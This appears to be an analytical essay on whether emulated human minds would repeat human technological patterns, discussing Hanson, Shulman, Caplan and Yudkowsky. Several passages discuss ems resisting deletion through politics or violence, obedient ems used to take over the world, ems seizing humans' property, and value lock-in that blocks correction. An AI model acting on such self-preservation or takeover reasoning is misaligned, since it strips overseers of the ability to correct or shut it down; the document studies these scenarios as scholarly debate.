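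Simple error correction makes stored information extremely durable. Suppose that each copy of a document has a 1 per cent chance of being damaged between inspections. If an institution keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the chance that at least two are damaged is about 0.03 per cent. With nine copies, the chance that at least five are damaged is about 1 in 80 million. The institution replaces damaged copies after each inspection, so the damage doesn't accumulate. Finnveden and his colleagues argue that such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, unless something outside it intervened.

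The claim is that this is possible, not that it is likely. This lock-in would be much more serious than a bad keyboard, because the institution could prevent people from correcting its mistakes. The American constitution of 1787 protected slavery. If its framers had been able to enforce their original agreement forever, the amendment that abolished slavery in 1865 could not have passed.

One objection is that an exact copy of an instruction does not preserve its meaning. The British navy could have kept a perfect copy of an order to issue "lime juice" and still switched from lemons to limes. An institution could ask an emulated founder what he meant, but he would first have to learn about a world that had changed completely. He might change his mind while learning, or give different answers depending on who explained it to him. Restoring him to his original state would prevent this drift,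 but he would then have to learn about the new world again.

Error correction also relies on the original being right and on damage striking each copy independently. Developers cannot yet confirm that an AI system has the goals they meant to give it. If they made a mistake, the institution would protect it just as carefully. An attacker could also use a weakness shared by every copy to corrupt all nine at once, and the majority vote would not correct the damage.

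An institution with fixed goals could also fall behind its rivals. If it grows 1 per cent a year more slowly than a competitor that is free to adapt, its size relative to that competitor will halve in about 70 years and fall to about a thousandth of its starting level in 700. Finnveden and his colleagues recognise that a lasting institution would need enough power to defend itself, which it might get if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to establish it. Those powers would have to solve the same coordination problem that keeps railway gauges in place, but on a far larger scale and with much more to lose. They would only have to solve it once, because the institution could then stop anyone from leaving.

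## Would emulated human minds repeat human history?

An institution could consult emulations of its founders to interpret its goals. These emulations, or ems, would still think like people but live in very different circumstances, because their owners could copy them, speed them up and restore earlier versions. AI systems differ from people in both their minds and their circumstances, so if they don't follow one of the patterns in human technology, either difference could be the reason. If ems didn't follow it, the reason would have to be their circumstances, so they would be a cleaner test than AI systems.

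Nobody can yet test whether emulated human minds would repeat human history. Most predictions about such minds come from Robin Hanson, who wrote a book of them, and from his critics.

### How close is anyone to emulating a brain?

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for emulating a human brain. Its estimates suggested that this might be feasible by mid-century, according to *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010). *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes the process as researchers now understand it. They record the activity of neurons in a living animal. After it dies, they preserve its brain with chemicals, usually cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices under a microscope and trace how the neurons connect. They then build a computer model of the network, adjust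 it to match the recordings, and give it a simulated or robotic body to see whether it behaves like the animal.

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on a woman's diary might imitate her style, but if someone asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would recall the memory or say it had none. Only an emulation could show whether human cognition causes a pattern of technological development, because it would make her mistakes for the same reasons she did.

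Mapping the wiring of brains has become much cheaper. The first complete wiring diagram, of a tiny worm, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. Researchers have also mapped the whole brains of several adult fruit flies. But no one has recorded single electrical pulses from nearly all of an animal's neurons at once. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) calls this shortage of data the main obstacle to emulation. It projects that emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts its emulation a few decades away.

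In March 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded a fruit fly. Its model covered more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that Eon had joined existing models of a fly's brain and body, and that neuroscientists accused the company of misrepresenting the result. One critic, Kenneth Hayworth, was an adviser to Eon and had urged it not to make the claim without very good evidence. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Hanson, another adviser, reposted the criticism.

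Learning may be the hardest part to copy. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo written with help from Claude, notes that most brain models have fixed connections and so cannot form new memories. If a model's connections changed according to slightly wrong rules, it might resemble the original at first but then learn and feel differently, like someone who has taken a drug for years. Such an emulation would be poor evidence about human inventors, because they have to learn from their failures.

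### A world of copied workers

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that these problems have been solved and emulation is cheap, then uses standard results from economics and other sciences to work out what would follow. He also assumes that nobody understands brains well enough to make more than a limited set of tweaks to an emulated mind. Each emulated mind therefore keeps the mental habits of the person it copies, which allows him to apply human social science.

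In his scenario, employers usually copy whole teams. For common kinds of work, they create a team's members together and end or retire them together, so the team almost never breaks up. All the copies of one person form a clan, and the 1,000 most productive clans earn most of the wages. Ems trust their clans more than people trust their families, so clans can raise money, take legal responsibility for their members and negotiate their pay. Team-mates might also read one another's surface thoughts by putting matching parts of their brains into matching states.

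Copying drives wages down, because if an em earned much more than it cost to run, someone would make another copy to compete with it. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time employers can choose among 1,000 scanned people and 1,000 useful tweaks.

Hanson settled on an estimate that the economy would double every month. He based it partly on the historical growth rates he had used in his debate with Yudkowsky and partly on manufacturing. Some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. The argument depends on the assumption about the other half, because a single part that took a year to make would increase the copying time to a year.

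Such an economy could grow by building more factories, computers and ems, so Hanson expects innovation to matter less than it does today, though still a great deal. He suggests that ems might change patents from property to liability, which would normally let anyone use an invention if they paid for it, without the delay of getting permission. He also expects equipment and buildings to wear out sooner, because owners in a fast-growing economy have less reason to make them last. With such short-lived buildings, the factory owners who waited decades to electrify would have had to rebuild much earlier.

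Other frictions remain in his scenario. Firms are larger and better managed, but shifting coalitions of clans may dominate firms and cities, which would make lobbying and policy changes expensive. Clans may also favour their own members, which makes expert advice less trustworthy. In *Emulations Go Foom* (Hanson, 2008), a post from the debate, he had predicted that competing standards, marketing and regulation would help decide who gained most from ems, as they had with computers.

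Ems would also age. Hanson thinks that any complex system becomes less flexible as it adapts to one environment, and he has made the same argument about software. In the book, an em can't compete with younger ones after a few subjective centuries (centuries as the em experiences them), though in Klein (2016), *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, he puts a useful career at perhaps one subjective century. Competition would therefore remove experts who clung to old methods, if customers could tell that younger experts did better. Sailors and captains could not make that kind of judgment for most of the history of scurvy.

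### A month that lasts 83 years

Hanson expects a typical emulated mind, or em, to run at 1,000 times human speed, and he calls an em at that speed a kilo-em. This speed would shorten every delay that comes from thinking, but every other delay would feel 1,000 times as long to the em.

| Event | Calendar time | Time for a kilo-em |
|---|---|---|
| Signal delay on a long internet connection | 0.1 seconds | 100 seconds |
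| Delivery across a city | 1 hour | 6 weeks |
| Laboratory experiment | 1 month | 83 years |
| Regulatory review | 2 years | 2,000 years |

An em chemist who started a one-month experiment and kept running at full speed might retire before it finished. She could pause or slow down instead, and slowing down would reduce the cost of running her roughly in proportion to her speed. But she would return to colleagues who had experienced 83 years of work. They would have made little progress on questions that needed experiments, though they might have rewritten the software and replaced the theories and technical terms she knew. Ems who worked at different speeds would misunderstand one another more than people of different generations do now.

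Distance would also matter again. Hanson calculates that kilo-ems must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light makes the round trip in a ten-thousandth of a second, which a kilo-em would experience as a tenth of a second, about as long as a quick human reaction. Between London and New York, a reply would take at least 37 subjective seconds. Ems in the two cities would have to write to each other, and they could easily develop different standards, as the early railways did.

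Hanson's figures imply that a kilo-em would experience slow economic growth. If output doubles every 83 subjective years, it grows by about 0.8 per cent per subjective year, well below the growth of the world economy today. This fits his view that speed alone should not raise growth much, since factories still take time to build more factories. Slower ems would experience faster growth, which explains why he expects their jobs to change before their careers end. An em at human speed, for example, would live through 1,200 doublings in a century.

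The economist Bryan Caplan, reviewing the book on Econlib in 2016, called monthly doubling its "single craziest claim". He wrote that hundreds of bottlenecks would prevent it, including something as simple as zoning, and that biological humans would have to do any crucial task that ems did badly. Hanson replied, also on Econlib, that a sceptic could have said the same before farming or industry. He accepted that regulation would delay the start of the em economy, but thought the chance to dominate the world would eventually persuade some city or nation to remove the obstacles. Caplan answered that growth this fast would keep meeting new obstacles at an accelerating rate.

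If planning permission took a year, an economy that doubled every month would have to grow 4,096-fold while the application was pending. An em official running at 1,000 times human speed could do a year's reading in about nine hours. But if the official had to see whether a site flooded in winter, thinking faster would not shorten the wait. Caplan's doubts are therefore more convincing for land, materials and physical tests than for paperwork.

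Speed would also make rare events more frequent in calendar time. Caplan supposed that each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing the property of biological humans, and calculated a risk of around 40 per cent per calendar year, which corresponds to about 100 generations a year (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). Laws and technical standards would also change quickly in calendar time. A standard that lasted 200 subjective years, long enough to seem permanent to the ems who used it, would last ten weeks for humans.

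### Would employers copy ordinary people?

Caplan also accused Hanson of assuming that ems are "just as human as you or me" while claiming to avoid the philosophy of mind. His evidence was that Hanson calls ems the reader's descendants and hardly describes the lives of biological humans. Hanson replied that these were complaints about language and emphasis. He said ordinary words for people were natural because he was applying the human sciences to ems, and he thought little would happen to biological humans in the period. Caplan found this last claim bizarre, since Hanson expects biological humans to become extremely rich almost overnight.

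The dispute over whether ems would be conscious matters a great deal for how people should treat them, but less for what they would invent. An em that behaved exactly like James Lind would boil the lemon juice, as he did, whether or not it was conscious.

Caplan's objection about selection matters more to the forecast. Employers would copy only a tiny fraction of humanity, and he expects them to choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If so, evidence about how people usually behave would be a poor guide to ems. Caplan argued separately that owners might motivate ems with pain. Hanson responded by comparing ems to the few hundred most productive people alive, and said that employers rarely get creativity and initiative by threats. Caplan replied that Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, feared execution and still produced a bomb quickly.

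Both kinds of selection are plausible, because employers want different things from a bookkeeper and an inventor. Docile ems would be easier to manage, but they would also be less likely to tell an employer that a method had failed. For example, a navy with obedient surgeons might have taken even longer to stop issuing lime juice that was ineffective against scurvy.

In a 2008 comment on *Emulations Go Foom*, Yudkowsky classed emulated human minds (ems) as part of the "modified-human family", with the usual human disadvantages. His examples included resentment of exploitation and smart people who seemed nice at first "all slowly going insane in the same way". That kind of insanity would be worse for ems than for people, because every copy of a mind would share its weaknesses.

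### Copies that would die for one another

In Hanson's account, clans of ems still bargain, lobby and favour their friends. Shulman argues that competition would produce more unified groups, which he calls superorganisms, made up of related ems who will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. A superorganism could delete any copy that was tired, outdated or unlucky in an experiment and give its hardware to a better one. When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest gain in productivity would let the superorganism outbid ems that wanted to survive.

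Some people might accept these terms. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Shulman acknowledges that the question was not about copies that exist side by side, so the survey is only weak evidence that an em would agree to die for another copy.

A superorganism would have much less friction from conflicting interests. It could test copies of an em in staged situations, keep a version that proved loyal, and replace each working copy with that version before the copy's values had time to change. It could also sell an improved em without relying on patents, because its members would not make unauthorised copies of themselves. Two rival states could form joint inspection teams of ems from both sides, and regularly reset the inspectors so that they could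 not use what they had learned to plan an attack.

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that successful species and organisations share values closely in small groups but much less in large ones. Agents can share values perfectly and still co-ordinate badly, as Cursor's planning agents later did when they kept reversing one another's changes. Hanson thought contracts and property rights would bring most of the benefits at a lower cost. For example, an em could agree before it was copied that the copy's life would end when the copy could no longer pay for its hardware.

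He also pointed out that a group that always went back to a single version would innovate much less, because it might have no easy way to combine what copies had learned in different jobs. In his book, Hanson estimates that using copies for only one short task cuts costs by a factor of two or three but gives up the chance to learn from the task. If an em that keeps its memories costs 2.5 times as much per task at first, and each task cuts the cost of its next one by 1 per cent, it would become cheaper than the short-lived copies after about 91 tasks. Shulman's method allows for saving a new version after an em has learned something useful, but one saved version could not hold what thousands of specialists had each learned separately.

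In "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", a chapter of the 2008 debate, Shulman described a case that tests Hanson's faith in contracts. Millions of copies of a programmer called Alice work in a Google server farm, all specialised in the same programming language. A new language appears, and copies of Bob, who know it, offer to do the work for less. The Alices earn too little to pay for thousands of hours of retraining, so they expect Google to delete them. Shulman asked whether they would comply peacefully or use politics and violence to survive.

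The Alices would also try to keep the old language in use because they could die if a new one replaced it. Human programmers resist a new language because learning it is tedious and their old skills lose value, but their survival rarely depends on it. A population of narrowly trained copies could therefore defend a bad standard more fiercely than people ever have. An agreement made before copying would help only if someone could enforce it against millions of ems at once.

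Shulman further concluded that if ems were obedient enough to accept mass deletion, whoever controlled them could also use them to take over the world. Hanson doubted that early ems would be that loyal, since employers would choose them for sanity and high earnings, and he noted that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. If Hanson is right, disputes among copies would continue much as they do among people. Shulman's view implies that many disputes within each group of copies would disappear, though the groups would still compete with one another.

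### What happens once ems can be edited?

Hanson assumed that ems would be hard to improve, but ems themselves could work on the problem. In "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", Shulman used *s* for knowledge, measured in researcher-years spent on improving emulation, *h* for the project's hardware, and *e* for the number of researchers that one unit of hardware can run:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, knowledge doubles at a steady interval, and ten times as much hardware cuts that interval to a tenth. If knowledge stops improving *e*, progress continues only at a constant rate. Shulman reasoned that a few thousand people would have built the first affordable em, so a project that could then run millions of em researchers should improve ems explosively.

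Hanson called this a basic economic confusion, arguing that a project that used its own ems for research would lose the income from renting them out, and that rivals with money could do research too. Yudkowsky answered that the project would get its ems wholesale while everyone else paid retail. Hanson's objection weakens the claim that one project would leave the rest behind, but it doesn't show that research would stay slow.

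Hardware is a more immediate limit. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one em at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 20,000 each, all the AI chips that forecasters expect to exist at the end of 2027 could run about 5,000 ems, or five at a thousand times human speed if the hardware needed is proportional to speed. These figures are rough, and better chips would be available by the time anyone could emulate a person, but running Shulman's millions of researchers would require about a thousandth as many chips per em.

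Hanson expected savings of that size. He thought engineers would quite easily find several orders of magnitude of improvement by cutting corners in the emulation and checking that the em stayed sane. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who could make an em a thousand times more efficient without driving it mad would also understand it well enough to upgrade it. Hanson explained that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed. Removing irrelevant detail would teach engineers little about how to make a mind reason better, while finding a simpler way to do what neurons do might teach them a lot. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody yet knows which biological details are necessary, so either Hanson or Yudkowsky could be right.

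Engineers might also improve ems by the trial and error that Sotala described, keeping only the altered copies that worked best. Shulman expected most altered copies to be impaired or mentally ill. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would live ten subjective years in under four days, so engineers could run about 100 ten-year trials in a row each calendar year. Shulman feared that competition would force owners to adopt profitable changes that risked causing insanity or altering the ems' values.

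Hanson expects editing to be slower and shallower. He thinks ems would lose some interest in art, sex or parenting before they lost any major human ability. He expects the features that support social life, or that everyone relies on as shared standards, to last longest. The table combines these arguments for the five patterns.

| Pattern | Ems nobody has edited | What editing might change |
|---|---|---|
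| Slowness | Remains wherever work waits for experiments or materials | Little, except through better choice of experiments |
| Error | Remains, with the same blind spots throughout a clan | Removes some human weaknesses and may add new ones |
| Institutional friction | Falls within loyal groups, remains between them | More loyalty, but rival owners would still disagree |
| Lock-in | Weaker for buildings, possibly stronger for skills | Faster retraining; shared standards still need agreement |
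| Miscommunication | Rare between recent copies, worse across distance and speed | Easier sharing of memories, with the same signal delays |

Neither Hanson nor his critics expected the unedited period to last long. Anna Salamon, describing joint work with Shulman, said that emulation is "not a stable resting point" (Salamon, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*). Hanson estimates that the whole em era would last a year or two, though a kilo-em would experience that as one or two thousand years.

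Even that may be too long, because Hanson assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* observes that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. The first human ems would then probably appear in a world that already had very capable AI systems, which could help engineers edit the ems from the start. The ems would also have to compete with those systems for work and hardware, and owners would have little reason to make many copies of an unedited human mind that was no longer worth its running costs.
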